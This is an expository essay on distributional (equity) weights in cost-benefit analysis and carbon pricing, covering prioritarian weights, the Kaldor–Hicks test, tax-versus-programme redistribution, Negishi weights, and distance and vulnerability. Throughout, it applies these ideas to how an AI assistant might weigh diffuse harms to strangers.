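In Freeman and Groom's simpler version, extra priority adds a fixed amount to η. Here the equivalent addition rises as income falls, from 0.24 at half the reference income to 0.30 at a tenth and 0.48 at a fiftieth. The weight grows without limit as income falls towards the zero point of $500. Where to set that point is a moral choice, and moving it to $100 would reduce the weight at $5,000 from 20 to about 16.

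Very large weights can make everyone else's losses almost irrelevant, which Acland calls the "tyranny of the poor". Acland therefore limits weights to between 0.2 and 5, even though they reflect only diminishing marginal utility. The upper limit applies to incomes below about $14,000 and the lower limit to incomes above about $140,000, after taxes and benefits and adjusted for household size. About 85% of American households fall between these incomes, but the same cap would work badly for carbon dioxide because someone on $1,400 would get the same weight as someone on $14,000.

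### The prioritarian cost of carbon

Adler and colleagues used the RICE model to compare a prioritarian social cost of carbon with a utilitarian one. With American incomes as the reference and γ at 1, the prioritarian estimates ranged from $2,000 to $5,100 per tonne of carbon dioxide for values of η from 0 to 3. As with FUND, the estimates were much lower with African incomes as the reference.

These figures don't isolate the effect of extra priority, because the utilitarian version used a pure rate of time preference of 1% a year and the prioritarian version used none. That difference alone raises the prioritarian estimate. The prioritarian estimate was higher for every reference income when η was at least 0.5, but the gap narrowed as η rose.

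Extra priority can also reduce the estimate. If the person who pays to cut emissions is poorer than the people who will benefit later, a higher γ gives more weight to the payer's sacrifice. This happens in RICE when African incomes are the reference, because every region in the model keeps growing, so all future regions are richer than Africa is today. An assistant that followed this model would charge a typical African user less per tonne the more priority it gave to the worse off.

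A common defence of time preference is that, without it, people today might have to make enormous sacrifices for the many generations to come. Adler and colleagues found that moderate priority for the worse off also prevents extreme estimates. Even at η = 0, a γ of 0.3 was enough. This priority protects people today when they are poorer than their descendants, without giving later lives less weight just because they come later.

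### The judgement in an unweighted sum

Analysts can't avoid these disputes by leaving weights out, because, as Fleurbaey and Hammitt point out, "unweighted" means equally weighted. The American guidelines of 2023 called such estimates "traditionally-weighted" for this reason, as McKenney (2023) explains in *Updating Circular A-4*.

A person's weight is how much well-being a dollar brings them multiplied by how much society values their well-being. If the weighted sum is meant to measure social welfare, giving everyone a weight of 1 implies that this product is the same for rich and poor. Fleurbaey and Hammitt show that the product can be the same under every distribution of income only if the distribution makes no difference to welfare. Welfare would then be the same whether two people had $50,000 each or one had $99,000 and the other had $1,000, which few people believe.

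Unweighted sums can also give contradictory results. Suppose Ann earns $20,000 and lives on a quiet street, while Bob earns $80,000 and lives beside a motorway, and each of them finds the noise as bad as losing a fifth of their income. A policy would swap their incomes and homes. Ann would pay up to $55,000 of her new income for the swap, because $25,000 with noise is as good as $20,000 without it. Bob would need $44,000 on top of his new income, because $64,000 without noise is as good as $80,000 with it. The policy passes because Ann's gain exceeds Bob's loss by $11,000. But once it has taken effect, a policy to swap them back passes by the same amount.

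This is a numerical version of a cycle that Fleurbaey and Hammitt describe. Fixed weights don't prevent such cycles, but weights that change with people's incomes can. An assistant's small penalties won't make anyone trade places, so it is unlikely to produce such a cycle. The example still shows that the unweighted total can't measure how good things are, because such a measure would have to rise with each swap yet end at its starting value, which is impossible.

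A defender of unweighted sums can reply that they were meant only to test whether the winners could compensate the losers, not to measure welfare. Acland and Greenberg agree that weights would spoil this test. They give the example of a policy under which a corporate lawyer gains $100 and a cleaner loses $90. It passes because the lawyer could pay the cleaner $95. If the lawyer pays nothing, anyone who calls the result a $10 gain for society is siding with the lawyer.

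Some economists argue that everyone gains from an unweighted cost-benefit test in the long run, since some policies favour the rich and others the poor. Acland and Greenberg answer that rich people will pay more for the same gain in well-being, so policies that favour them pass the test more often. An assistant that applied the test would repeat this bias across millions of choices.

Equal weights need a defence as much as unequal ones do. The welfare case for weighting doesn't prove that equal weights are wrong. Someone might defend them by appealing to what people deserve, or by arguing that governments should deal with inequality in other ways.

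### Beyond governments

Economists developed these arguments for governments, which are supposed to serve everyone they affect. A private person is usually free to put their own interests ahead of a stranger's. An assistant acting for that person is presumably free to put the person's interests first too, which limits what the welfare argument can require of it.

The welfare case applies most directly when an assistant compares strangers with each other. If two routes suit the user equally well and one brings noise to poorer homes, the user's interests give no reason to prefer either, so the assistant has to decide whose loss is greater. Who caused the noise doesn't affect the answer, so a city planner, a lorry driver and a navigation app would all need the same information about what residents lose.

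When the user's interests conflict with those of strangers, the argument establishes how large the strangers' losses are, but not how far the assistant may favour the user. In the earlier example, a cheaper flight saves a user on $80,000 $40 but does $30 of harm to people on $20,000, which counts as $120 at η = 1. An impartial assistant would recommend the more expensive flight. If it could count the user's well-being four times as much as a stranger's, the harm would count as only $30, and it would recommend the cheaper flight. The same harm to people on $80,000 would then count as $7.50. Favouring the user reduces the weight of all harms to strangers by the same proportion, so a dollar of harm to the poorer group still counts four times as much as a dollar of harm to people on $80,000.

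Governments can also compensate people, which most private agents can't or don't do. Compensation affects even the official calculations. *The social cost of carbon and inequality* (Kornek, Klenert and colleagues, 2019) found that if even one country fails to compensate poor households that suffer disproportionate damage, the social cost of carbon rises everywhere.

Extra priority for the worse off is harder to apply to a private agent. Anyone who wants to avoid harming others has a reason to care how much a loss hurts, which depends partly on diminishing marginal utility. But they can accept this without believing they also have a duty to make the distribution of well-being fairer. Prioritarians would reply that a loss to a badly off person is worse whoever causes it, but this is a substantive moral view that many users of an assistant will not share.

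## The objection that redistribution belongs to taxes and transfers

Many economists agree that a dollar is worth more to a poor person and still oppose equity weights. They think each decision about a road, a regulation or a flight should produce the largest total gain in money, and that governments should then share out the gain through taxes and benefit payments. A designer who accepted this would keep the penalty for harm to other people but set every weight to 1.

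### The Kaldor–Hicks test

This view relies on the Kaldor–Hicks test, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. A change passes the test if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. To apply it, an analyst adds up what the winners would pay for the change and subtracts what the losers would demand to accept it.

In *Introduction to Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Harberger (2008) describes the method as three rules: analysts value benefits at what people would pay for them, value costs at what people would accept to bear them, and add up the dollars regardless of whose they are. Harberger expects that nearly everyone would say an extra dollar does more good in a poor person's hands, but keeps the third rule because economists know how to measure efficiency. They can tell a government that a farm policy wastes $800 million and let it decide whether the policy's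 other merits are worth that much.

*Benefit–Cost Analysis and Distributional Weights* (2016) notes that economists have been describing the test's flaws since 1941. One flaw is that a swap and its reversal can both pass, as in the example of Ann and Bob.

### The leaking transfer

Suppose one person earns $100,000, another earns $10,000, and η is 1. A dollar to the poorer person then counts ten times as much as a dollar to the richer one. A policy that takes $100 from the richer person passes a weighted test even if only $11 reaches the poorer one and the other $89 is wasted.

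Harberger (1978) opposed weights partly because they could justify very wasteful projects. Under the 2023 American guidelines, which set η at 1.4, weights can justify even more waste. Kenkel, a Cornell economist who commented on the draft, calculated a weight of 0.186 for the richest fifth of Americans and 10.739 for the poorest fifth. With these weights, taking $1,000 from the richest fifth would be worthwhile even if the poorest fifth received only $20, because the weighted cost is $186 and the weighted benefit is $215.

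The $11 transfer isn't absurd in terms of well-being, since the richer person loses 0.1% of their income and the poorer person gains 0.11%. It seems wrong mainly because there must be a better way to help. Harberger's 2008 text describes a project that costs one group $1,000 and brings another group $500. With weights of 0.5 and 1.5, the cost counts as $500 and the benefit as $750, so the project passes. But a government could simply give the second group $500, which would help them just as much and waste nothing.

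Harberger admits that real transfers have costs too. Taxes discourage work, and collecting and distributing the money takes staff. If a third of the money is lost along the way, a project that costs $900 and delivers $600 is as good as a transfer. A weighted test would never prefer the more wasteful of two ways to help the same people at the same cost, but it can approve a bad project if nobody considers the better alternative.

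This reasoning supports limiting the weights, not setting them all to 1. Kenkel cites a textbook estimate that American taxpayers pay $1.50 to $2 for every dollar a welfare programme delivers. The textbook concludes that a disadvantaged person's weight should be at most 1.5 to 2 times an advantaged person's. But a society willing to pay $1.50 to give a poor person a dollar should also be willing to pay $1.20 to spare that person a dollar of harm, and equal weights would rule this out.

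*On the Use of Distributional Weights in Social Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1980), a reply to Harberger's paper of the same title, describes a second part of his case. Weights can lead to income taxes whose marginal rates fall as income rises, which most people find unfair. A higher rate in the lowest bracket discourages extra work only in that bracket but also raises money from everyone above it, so the calculation favours high rates near the bottom. This is awkward for anyone using weights to design a tax, which an AI assistant doesn't do.

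An assistant that gives more weight to harms to poorer people could still cause the wasteful trade in the first example. At η = 1, it would have a user on $100,000 give up as much as $100 to spare someone on $10,000 a loss of $10. Both would be better off if the user kept the $100, did the harm and sent the other person $20. The objection therefore depends on whether anyone actually compensates the poorer person.

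### Why taxes might do it better

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *Distributional Objectives Should Affect Taxes but Not Program Choice or Design*, proved that, under certain assumptions, a government that cares about the poor should take this concern into account when setting taxes but not when choosing programmes. Suppose two programmes cost the government the same and bring the following benefits to one richer and one poorer person.

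| | Richer person | Poorer person | Left for the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme A | $10 | $2 | $0 |
| Programme B | $2 | $8 | $0 |
| Programme A with a tax change | $2 | $8 | $2 |

With a weight of 0.5 for the richer person and 2 for the poorer one, A scores 9 and B scores 17. But the government can choose A, raise the richer person's tax by $8 and cut the poorer person's by $6. Each is then as well off as under B, and the government has $2 left over.

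The tax change doesn't discourage work any more than programme B does. Under B, someone who moves from the lower income to the higher one loses $6 of benefits. Under A with the tax change, the same move also costs $6. Hylland and Zeckhauser's proof makes this kind of tax change at every income and shows that the programme with the largest unweighted net benefit, combined with the right taxes, can match or beat any other.

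In *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) extended the argument to legal rules. Suppose high earners pay 30% income tax and courts adopt a rule that shifts another 1% of their income to the poor. They then keep 69 cents of each extra dollar, as they would under a 31% income tax, so the rule discourages work as much as the tax would. The rule also distorts the activity it covers.

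Their main example concerns accidents. When everyone who causes an accident pays for the harm, the cost per person is $1,000, including precautions. Courts could instead charge rich people more and poor people less, so that the cost rises steadily from $500 for someone with no income to $2,000 for someone earning $100,000. The rich would then take too much care and the poor too little. If incomes are spread evenly over that range, the average cost would be $1,250. With the original rule and a steeper income tax, everyone could be as well off as under the redistributive rule, and the government would collect $250 more per person.

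Equity weights could cause both distortions in an assistant. At η = 1, a user who earns twice as much gives up twice as many dollars to avoid the same harm, so the penalty works a little like a tax on earnings, though it would probably be too small to change how much anyone works. The excessive precautions could matter more, because users would spend more to avoid harm than the victims would need as compensation for it.

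Both proofs require a government that can observe incomes and adjust the tax schedule accordingly. Hylland and Zeckhauser also assume that people have the same tastes, that nobody migrates, and that taxes and programmes are chosen together in a single decision. Total benefits must not depend on how income is distributed, and each person's share must depend only on their income. Kaplow and Shavell allow an exception for activities that go closely with leisure or replace it, since penalising or subsidising these can offset some of the tax's effect on work. In *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design*, Doligalski, Dworczak and colleagues (2025) let people differ in tastes as well as earning ability, and find that governments should leave markets for goods undistorted if the differences in taste meet certain conditions.

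Traffic noise is an exception to the assumption that harm depends only on income. If an assistant sends cars down one poor street, a tax cut for everyone on a low income helps the people on that street no more than it helps equally poor neighbours on quieter streets. Hylland and Zeckhauser accept that income taxes can't correct differences within an income group. They would give up some total benefit to spread the rest more evenly within each group. This is a reason to avoid always sending cars down the same street, whether it is rich or poor.

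Hylland and Zeckhauser also say that if decisions about taxes and programmes are completely independent, a group that wants a fairer distribution should pursue it through both. An assistant's designer is in this position, with no say over tax rates and no reason to expect a legislature to respond to the assistant's choices.

### Whether governments do the offsetting

David Weisbach, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues that an agency that regulates pollution or roads knows its own field but lacks the competence to redistribute income, so it should leave that to specialists. Kenkel similarly argues that agencies have no expertise in trading efficiency against equality. An agency that prefers $25 billion for the poorest fifth to $100 billion for the richest fifth accepts a 75% loss, and Kenkel thinks elected officials should decide whether that is worthwhile.

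An agency may be unable even to describe who gains and loses from a regulation. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, points out that a company may pass the cost of a regulation to its customers through higher prices or to its workers through lower wages. Many agencies would first have to build up the skills to work this out. Cordes would have agencies report efficiency and distribution separately and leave the weighting to the political process.

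This is a serious problem for an assistant, which would know less about its victims than a government agency does. But equal weights are a judgement about people's losses too. The lack of competence is a better argument for simple, cautious weights than for equal ones. (Whether a company has the authority to choose them is a separate question.)

Zachary Liscow, a law professor at Yale, answers the objection by arguing that taxes don't offset the losses of the poor in practice. Legislatures rarely adjust tax rates after an efficient policy favours the rich, so the poor lose from the policy and get nothing back.

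Harberger (2003), in *Reflections on Distributional Considerations and the Public Finances*, gives some evidence that governments redistribute little. American taxes took over a quarter of family income in 1966 but reduced the richest tenth's share of income by only about two percentage points, even under the assumptions that make them most progressive. In 1980, benefit payments and taxes together lowered the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all incomes are equal and 1 when one person has everything, from 0.483 to 0.435. Most of the change came from the payments. In Chile, taxes slightly increased inequality.

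These figures are old, and they measure how much governments redistribute in total, not whether they compensate the losers from a particular policy. Still, if taxes redistribute so little overall, it is hard to believe that they correct the side effects of millions of small decisions.

Kenkel takes weak redistribution as evidence of what the public wants. One study Kenkel cites finds that the American income tax would be optimal if aversion to inequality (η) were about 0.25, far below the guidelines' 1.4. At that value, someone on a tenth of the reference income would get a weight of only 1.8. The British estimates of about 1.5 also came from tax schedules but relied on the equal-sacrifice hypothesis. Because the two methods give such different results, tax schedules are weaker evidence about η than they would seem from either estimate alone. The lower figure may also reflect how much voters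 are willing to pay to help their fellow citizens, which is different from how much a poor person loses when someone harms them.

### Victims in another country

All these arguments assume one government that taxes both the winners and the losers. When an American takes a flight, some of the people harmed live in Niger or Bangladesh, and others haven't been born yet. The American government can tax the passenger but has no system for passing the money on to these people, and no world government collects income tax. In Kaplow and Shavell's example, the more efficient rule saves $250 a person, which the government can return to the people who bore the cost of accidents. If the victims live abroad, the saving stays with the user and the user's government.

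The German Environment Agency, which publishes official carbon values, relies on the same point. Eser and colleagues write that equity weights would be unnecessary if the people who cause climate damage compensated the victims immediately, but they consider this unrealistic, both between regions and over time. A company can do damage now and invest enough to pay for it later, because the same company receives the returns and pays for the damage. With carbon dioxide, nobody can guarantee that the returns on today's investments will go to the people who suffer the damage.

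So the proofs don't support using equal weights for harm across borders, but they don't establish that unequal weights are right either, since rich people have other ways to help poor people abroad.

### Aid and cash

One reply is that aid already moves money from rich countries to poor ones. But existing aid is part of the recipients' incomes, which the weights already reflect. Aid doesn't increase when someone takes a flight, so it doesn't compensate anyone for that flight.

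Another argument is that giving cash would do more good than avoiding emissions. Suppose a cleaner flight costs the user an extra $100 and prevents $30 of harm to people with a tenth of the user's income. At η = 1, that harm counts as $300, so a weighted assistant recommends the cleaner flight. But if the user took the cheaper flight and sent the $100 to equally poor people, and delivering it cost $15, the gain would count as $850. After subtracting the $300 of harm from the flight, the weighted net gain would be $550.

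The weights don't affect whether avoiding harm or giving cash is better here, because both options help people with the same income. Avoiding harm is better only if each dollar the user gives up prevents more than 85 cents of harm. Someone who wants to do as much good as possible with $100 should therefore be wary of a weighted penalty, because it can lead them to spend the money on preventing a much smaller loss.

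However, most users who save $100 on a flight will keep the money. An assistant that ignores the extra harm because the user could donate makes the same mistake as an analyst who treats possible compensation as real compensation. Even if the user did donate, the money would go to different people from the ones the flight harms. That matters to someone who believes people should repair the harm they do, though not to a utilitarian.

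Equity weights are also a poor tool for reducing global inequality. If every assistant used them, a farmer in Niger would suffer slightly less damage but would otherwise be as poor as before. Aid, trade and migration could change that farmer's life far more. But this matters only if the weights are meant to reduce inequality. Eser and colleagues use them to measure how much emissions reduce people's quality of life, and the weights can do that even if they barely change the distribution of income.

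### Negishi weights

Climate economists faced a version of this dispute when they built models with several regions. They used these models to find the policy that maximizes total well-being. If a dollar adds more well-being in poor regions, moving capital or consumption there from rich regions can raise the total, even when the transfer has nothing to do with the climate. The resulting policy therefore called for enormous international transfers, which the modellers considered politically unrealistic.

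They prevented this with Negishi weights, named after the economist Takashi Negishi. The idea is to multiply each region's well-being by a number that rises with its income:

Negishi weight = 1 / u′(c) = c^η

In the model, the value of a dollar is this weight times the dollar's marginal utility, c^(−η), and the product is always 1. A dollar therefore counts the same everywhere, as in the unweighted sum, and moving it between regions gains nothing. At η = 1.4, this requires counting a unit of well-being 25 times as much in a region with ten times the income.

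*Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (Lang, 2026) gives two further reasons for the method. In 1960, Negishi proved that maximising a suitably weighted sum of well-being finds the outcome that competitive markets would reach, which makes the calculation much easier. In RICE, one of the best-known regional models, the weights also lead to the same carbon price in every region, so the world cuts emissions at the lowest total cost in dollars.

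Critics say that Negishi weights freeze existing inequality. The modeller chooses the weights so that the current distribution of income counts as optimal, then uses the model to judge policies that affect rich and poor people differently. Lang also reports the complaint, also made about unweighted carbon estimates, that these models apply diminishing marginal utility over time but not between regions. Weights that change over time, as in RICE, can distort how much each region saves.

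The weights are harmless in a model that only simulates markets, because a simulation doesn't have to be fair. But anyone who uses the resulting carbon price as advice needs a moral justification, not just computational convenience, for giving more weight to rich people's well-being.

Lang compares Negishi weights with a utilitarian sum that counts everyone's well-being equally but also rules out international transfers. In theory, the utilitarian carbon price could be higher or lower than the Negishi one. It tends to be higher if poor countries suffer more damage from each extra tonne, and their population and income growth also affect it. In simulations with RICE, Lang found that a single worldwide carbon price in 2025 should be about 15% higher under the utilitarian sum. If prices can differ between regions, they rise in rich countries and fall in poor ones, and total emissions are 21%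 lower than with Negishi weights.

Much of the increase in the single price comes from Africa, where an extra tonne does the most damage and the population is growing fastest. The best worldwide price for Africa is more than twice the best one for the United States. Lang shows that, under some additional assumptions, Negishi weights work like a vote in which each dollar counts once, while the utilitarian sum is close to one vote per person.

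An increase of 15% is much smaller than the factor of nearly 8 that Prest and colleagues found for the social cost of carbon. But with a single worldwide price, poor people also pay to cut emissions, and the utilitarian sum gives their costs a high value too, which partly offsets the high value it gives to the harms they suffer. When an assistant recommends a more expensive flight to a rich user, that user bears the cost, so there is no such offset. The version with different regional prices is therefore a closer comparison, and it supports charging richer users more per tonne.

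### A right to pollute or a right to clean air

Defenders of Negishi weights can say that climate policy should deal with the climate and leave global inequality to other policies. *Coase Meets Negishi* (Lang, Kotchen and Gordon, 2026) shows that this separation doesn't settle who should bear the costs of climate damage and of cutting emissions. Even if everybody accepts the existing distribution of wealth, the answer depends on who has which rights.

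If polluters have a right to pollute, the people who would benefit from emission cuts have to pay for them. If people have a right to be free of pollution, polluters have to pay for the cuts and compensate victims for any remaining damage. Lang and colleagues derive welfare weights from each arrangement, which they call beneficiary-pays and polluter-pays weights. Both arrangements lead to an efficient outcome, meaning that nobody can gain without someone else losing. They differ only in how they divide the costs.

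Negishi weights correspond to a mixture of the two kinds of right and involve no payments between countries. The other arrangements do involve such payments. Lang and colleagues use these to define two kinds of payment that governments already argue about in climate talks, namely money for cutting emissions in other countries and compensation for "loss and damage".

Whether a decision redistributes depends on who already had the right in question, which weakens the claim that equity weights are a hidden form of redistribution. An assistant that keeps cars out of a street gives the residents something new if drivers have a right to make noise, but only protects what the residents already had if they have a right to quiet.

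But the polluter-pays weights apply to outcomes in which polluters pay, so an assistant can't use them to decide how large its penalty should be when nobody pays. They also follow from rights rather than from how much a loss hurts, so a rich victim with a right to clean air is owed compensation as much as a poor one.

### An action worth $150

Suppose an action is worth $150 to the user and does $95 of unweighted harm. The user has the reference income, the victims have half as much, and η is 1, so each dollar of harm counts double.

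| | User | Victims | Unweighted total | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Action without payment | +$150 | −$95 | +$55 | −$40 |
| Action, and victims receive $120 from the user | +$30 | +$25 | +$55 | +$80 |
| Action, and a third of the $120 goes to waste | +$30 | −$15 | +$15 | $0 |

If the victims receive the full payment, any amount between $95 and $150 leaves both sides better off. An assistant can then recommend the action without knowing η or anyone's income, provided that $95 is enough to compensate the victims. Even if some of the money is lost along the way, they can still be fully compensated as long as at least 63 cents of each dollar reaches them.

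The action goes ahead whether the victims have a right to be free of the harm or the user has a right to cause it. The right affects only who pays. If the victims hold it, the user has to pay them at least $95. If the user holds it, the victims could offer up to $95 to prevent the harm, which is less than the $150 the action is worth to the user.

Without payment, the decision depends on the weights. An assistant that weights everyone equally acts, because the $150 gain exceeds the $95 harm. The action is no longer worthwhile if the victims' weight relative to the user's exceeds 1.58. Their weight passes that threshold when their income is below 63% of the user's at η = 1, or below 72% at η = 1.4. If they have a tenth of the user's income, the harm counts as $950 even at η = 1.

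Direct compensation is impossible for harms like those from carbon dioxide emissions, because each person's share would be far below a cent. A company could collect the money in a fund, but the fund would miss many of the people harmed and couldn't compensate those who die before it pays out. The assistant should deduct from the harm only what the victims receive. Suppose the user pays $95 but only $60 reaches them. The remaining $35 of harm counts as $70 at double weight, which is $15 more than the $55 the user has left, so the action falls short by that amount.

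## Poverty, vulnerability and distance as separate reasons

Many of the people harmed by a flight's carbon dioxide are poor, badly protected against heat and far from the passenger. Because poverty, vulnerability and distance often occur together, an argument about one can be mistaken for an argument about another. Each is easier to judge by looking at people to whom only some of the three apply.

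Suppose the emissions from flights an assistant books make summers slightly hotter, so three people spend more on cooling their homes. The user earns $50,000, which is also the reference income, and η is 1.

| Person harmed | Income | Extra cooling cost | Income weight | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banker on another continent | $100,000 | $2 | 0.5 | $1 |
| Poor neighbour | $25,000 | $2 | 2 | $4 |
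| Wealthy but frail neighbour | $100,000 | $10 | 0.5 | $5 |

The poor neighbour's $2 counts four times as much as the banker's, even though the banker is much further away. The frail neighbour has the same low weight as the banker, but illness makes heat dangerous, so the frail neighbour's weighted harm is the largest.

### Distance and standing

People have standing in an analysis if their gains and losses count at all. Prest and colleagues describe three ways to treat harm to people outside the United States: leave it out, give it a weight of one, or give it an income weight. The banker's $2 would count as $0, $2 or $1 respectively. An income weight therefore gives extra weight to distant people only if they are poor.

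The social cost of carbon depends as much on whose harms are counted as on how they are weighted. According to Prest and colleagues, counting harms in the rest of the world can change the estimate about tenfold. During President Trump's first term, the official American estimate fell from $43 a tonne to between $3 and $5 when the government stopped counting harm abroad and also raised the discount rate.

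The best-known argument for ignoring distance is in Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). Someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning should wade in, even if it means muddy clothes. Singer's general principle is that people ought to prevent something bad if they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. The principle applies equally to a neighbour's child ten yards away and a stranger ten thousand miles away, and it still applies when millions of other people could help.

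Singer allows that people may know better how to help someone nearby. An assistant may likewise know less about harm abroad, but this affects its estimate of the harm, not how much weight the harm should get. If a flood will cost a distant household either $1 or $5, with equal probability, the expected loss is $3, and the uncertainty makes that figure less reliable but no smaller.

More than thirty years later, Singer wrote in *Outsiders* (2004) that he knew of nobody who had disputed the claim about distance itself. The disagreement is about special obligations to family, friends or fellow citizens. He proposes accepting such obligations only if an impartial argument can justify having them.

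### Helping one's own and harming strangers

Most people think parents may spend $100 on their own child instead of a stranger's, but it doesn't follow that they may take $100 from the stranger's child. This kind of partiality allows people to help some before others, whereas a penalty for diffuse harm applies to harming people who would otherwise have been left alone.

In *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, Goodin (1988) finds the same difference in international law, which he uses as a rough guide to settled moral opinion. Governments owe their own citizens more help than they owe foreigners. But a government may let a factory's fumes damage the health or property of its own citizens in cases where it may not let them do so across a border. It may also dam a river within its territory to the disadvantage of citizens downstream, but not one that flows into another country.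 American law at the time capped the liability of nuclear power companies at $560 million. Goodin argues that if an accident at a reactor in Detroit had polluted Canada, the cap would not have been recognised under international law for Canadian victims.

In these examples, governments have to be more careful about harming foreigners than about harming their own people, so shared citizenship doesn't simply make every duty stronger. One explanation is that citizens belong to a mutual-benefit society, in which they accept burdens in return for shared benefits, while foreigners get the burdens without the benefits. Goodin rejects this as a full account of citizenship because it would exclude severely disabled people who can never repay what they receive.

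The idea still fits some diffuse harms. Residents of Leonia put up with traffic that navigation apps send through their town, but many of them presumably use the same apps to drive through other towns. A farmer in Niger who never flies gets no comparable benefit in return for the damage from flights. This is a reason to take harm to the farmer more seriously, but it depends on the lack of a shared benefit, so it applies equally to a neighbour who can't afford a car.

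The law is limited evidence, because governments have let carbon dioxide cross borders since their countries industrialized. Even so, the usual case for partiality doesn't support discounting harm to foreigners. Pogge (1996), in *The bounds of nationalism*, also argues that priority for compatriots is limited in scope and can't justify current inequalities between countries.

### Four ways for a government to count harm abroad

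In *On International Equity Weights and National Decision Making on Climate Change*, Anthoff and Tol (2008) work out how different attitudes to foreigners would affect a national carbon price. They object to the usual equity weights, which use the world's average income as the reference. A European government that uses these weights values an illness caused by climate change below the same illness caused by air pollution, because Europeans are richer than the world average. Anthoff and Tol instead value harm at home in the usual way and consider four treatments of harm abroad.

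A government with no concern for foreigners ignores damage abroad. An altruistic government applies income weights but counts foreigners' well-being at only a fraction of its own citizens'. A government acting as a good neighbour applies the same weights and counts foreigners' well-being in full. A government that pays compensation counts each dollar of damage abroad as a dollar, because that is what it has to pay.

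The table gives their estimates from FUND, with η at 1 and a pure rate of time preference of 1%. The altruistic government counts foreigners' well-being at 10%. The figures are in 1995 dollars, converted here to prices per tonne of carbon dioxide.

| Attitude | United States | China | Sub-Saharan Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| No concern | $0.25 | $2.04 | $0.16 |
| Altruism at 10% | $3.64 | $2.34 | $0.25 |
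| Compensation | $9.21 | $3.46 | $5.14 |
| Good neighbour | $34.16 | $5.04 | $1.10 |

The American figure rises almost 140-fold from the top row to the bottom. The Chinese figure rises only two and a half times, because China bears much of the damage itself in this model. The old estimates are too low to use as prices, but the comparison between attitudes is still informative.

In the same model, adding up worldwide damages in dollars without weights gives a carbon price of $4.24 a tonne. An American who uses this sum, perhaps believing that it treats everyone alike, gets the same price as an altruistic American government would if it counted foreigners' well-being at about 12% of Americans'.

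Compensation costs the United States more than the unweighted sum because discounting reduces the value of future payments less. American taxpayers would make those payments, and their incomes grow more slowly in the model than those of most victims. For sub-Saharan Africa, compensation costs nearly five times as much as being a good neighbour, since most of the people to be compensated are richer than the Africans who would pay.

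In a 2010 summary of their work, Anthoff and Tol distinguish an altruist, who cares about other people in general, from a good neighbour, who cares about the harm she does to them. An assistant's penalty most closely matches the good neighbour's concern, because it covers only the harm the assistant does.

However, their method compares average incomes and ignores differences within a country, so the poor neighbour's $2 would count as $2. Anthoff and Tol say governments avoid weights at home because democracies give each person one vote, but an equity weight measures what a dollar is worth to someone, not what the person is worth. They also argue that, to be consistent, a government that adopts weights has to use them in all its decisions. By that standard, an assistant that weights carbon damage in Niger should also weight noise on a poor street nearby.

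Counting harms to distant people doesn't settle whose attitudes to risk and time an analyst should use. *Towards a representative social cost of carbon* (Dong, Tol and Wang, 2024) found that American and British researchers had contributed about two thirds of 323 papers on the social cost of carbon, and that African and Latin American researchers had contributed nothing. Recalculated using surveys from 76 countries, the cost was about $10 per tonne of carbon with the preferences of the median country and $4 with those of the median person, compared with $24 for the median expert. But someone who would rather have money now than later hasn't agreed to let other people harm their grandchildren at a low price, so the surveys are better evidence of how people manage their own money than of how much harm strangers may do to them.

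### Vulnerability

*Why Bioethics Needs a Concept of Vulnerability* opens with a common definition of vulnerability as being at increased risk of harm or less able to protect oneself from it. Both parts describe how much a person is likely to lose, so they belong in the estimate of harm. Already being badly off is a separate fact that should affect how much weight the harm gets.

A designer who mixes up these reasons can count the same illness twice. Suppose illness raises the frail neighbour's cooling bill from $2 to $10. If the designer sees that frail people suffer five times as much from heat and adds a "vulnerability weight" of 5, the weighted harm becomes $25 instead of $5, even though the $10 already includes the effect of the illness. For an equally frail person on $25,000, the correct weighted harm is $20, because the $10 loss reflects the frailty and the weight of 2 reflects the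 low income.

Vulnerability is also easy to count twice when using climate models. Agarwala and Tol (2026), in *Liabilities for the social cost of carbon*, assume that poorer countries are less able to cope with climate change, and that the share of income lost rises as income falls, with an elasticity of −0.36. A country with a tenth of the reference income then loses a share of its income 2.3 times as large as a country at the reference income does. If η is 1, its weighted damage per person is already 2.3 times as high. A designer who multiplied by 2.3 again to allow for vulnerability would make it 5.2 times as high.

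An assistant can just as easily overlook vulnerability. If the poor neighbour can't afford an air conditioner, the cooling bill doesn't rise, and an assistant that looks only at spending would record no harm. It should put a value on the hot nights the neighbour endures. Raising the weight wouldn't correct the error, because a harm recorded as zero stays zero at any weight.

Poor health can still be a reason to change the weight, because someone who is ill may be worse off than their income suggests. If the frail neighbour would give up $60,000 a year to be healthy, they are in that sense only as well off as a healthy person on $40,000. A weight based on $40,000 would be 1.25 instead of 0.5, and the $10 would count as $12.50. This doesn't count the illness twice, because the $10 measures what one hot summer costs the neighbour, while the higher weight reflects how badly off the neighbour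 already was.

Whether to give extra weight to people who are ill depends on the reason for the weighting. A prioritarian has a reason to give more weight to someone whose life is going badly. A utilitarian considers only how much good a dollar would do, and illness can increase or reduce that. Prioritarians also disagree about whether to judge how badly off someone is by their present condition or by their whole life. A frail 85-year-old may be worse off today than a healthy 30-year-old but has already had 55 more years of life.

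Goodin goes further and treats vulnerability as the source of many duties. *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) argues that people have obligations well beyond those they owe through promises or commitments. *The Vulnerability Principle*, an online essay about the book, states its central claim that the more someone's interests depend on another person's actions, the greater that person's responsibility to protect them. This explains why parents have duties to children with whom they have no contract. Another essay on the same site, *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism*, replies that some special duties also arise from agreement or reciprocity.

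Goodin's principle supports having a penalty, since strangers depend to some extent on what an assistant does. But it doesn't obviously support an additional weight, because the estimate of harm already roughly measures how far a person's interests depend on one flight or one detour. The estimate is larger for a resident beside a newly recommended route, who depends heavily on the assistant's choice, than for a farmer in Niger, who depends on billions of choices and hardly at all on any one of them.

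### Harm as a wrong to be repaired

Some people think the victim's income and health don't matter in themselves, because whoever does harm should put it right. On this view, the banker should receive $2, the poor neighbour $2 and the frail neighbour $10. Courts in many countries similarly make a wrongdoer who injures an unusually fragile person pay for the whole injury, even if a healthier victim would have been hurt less.

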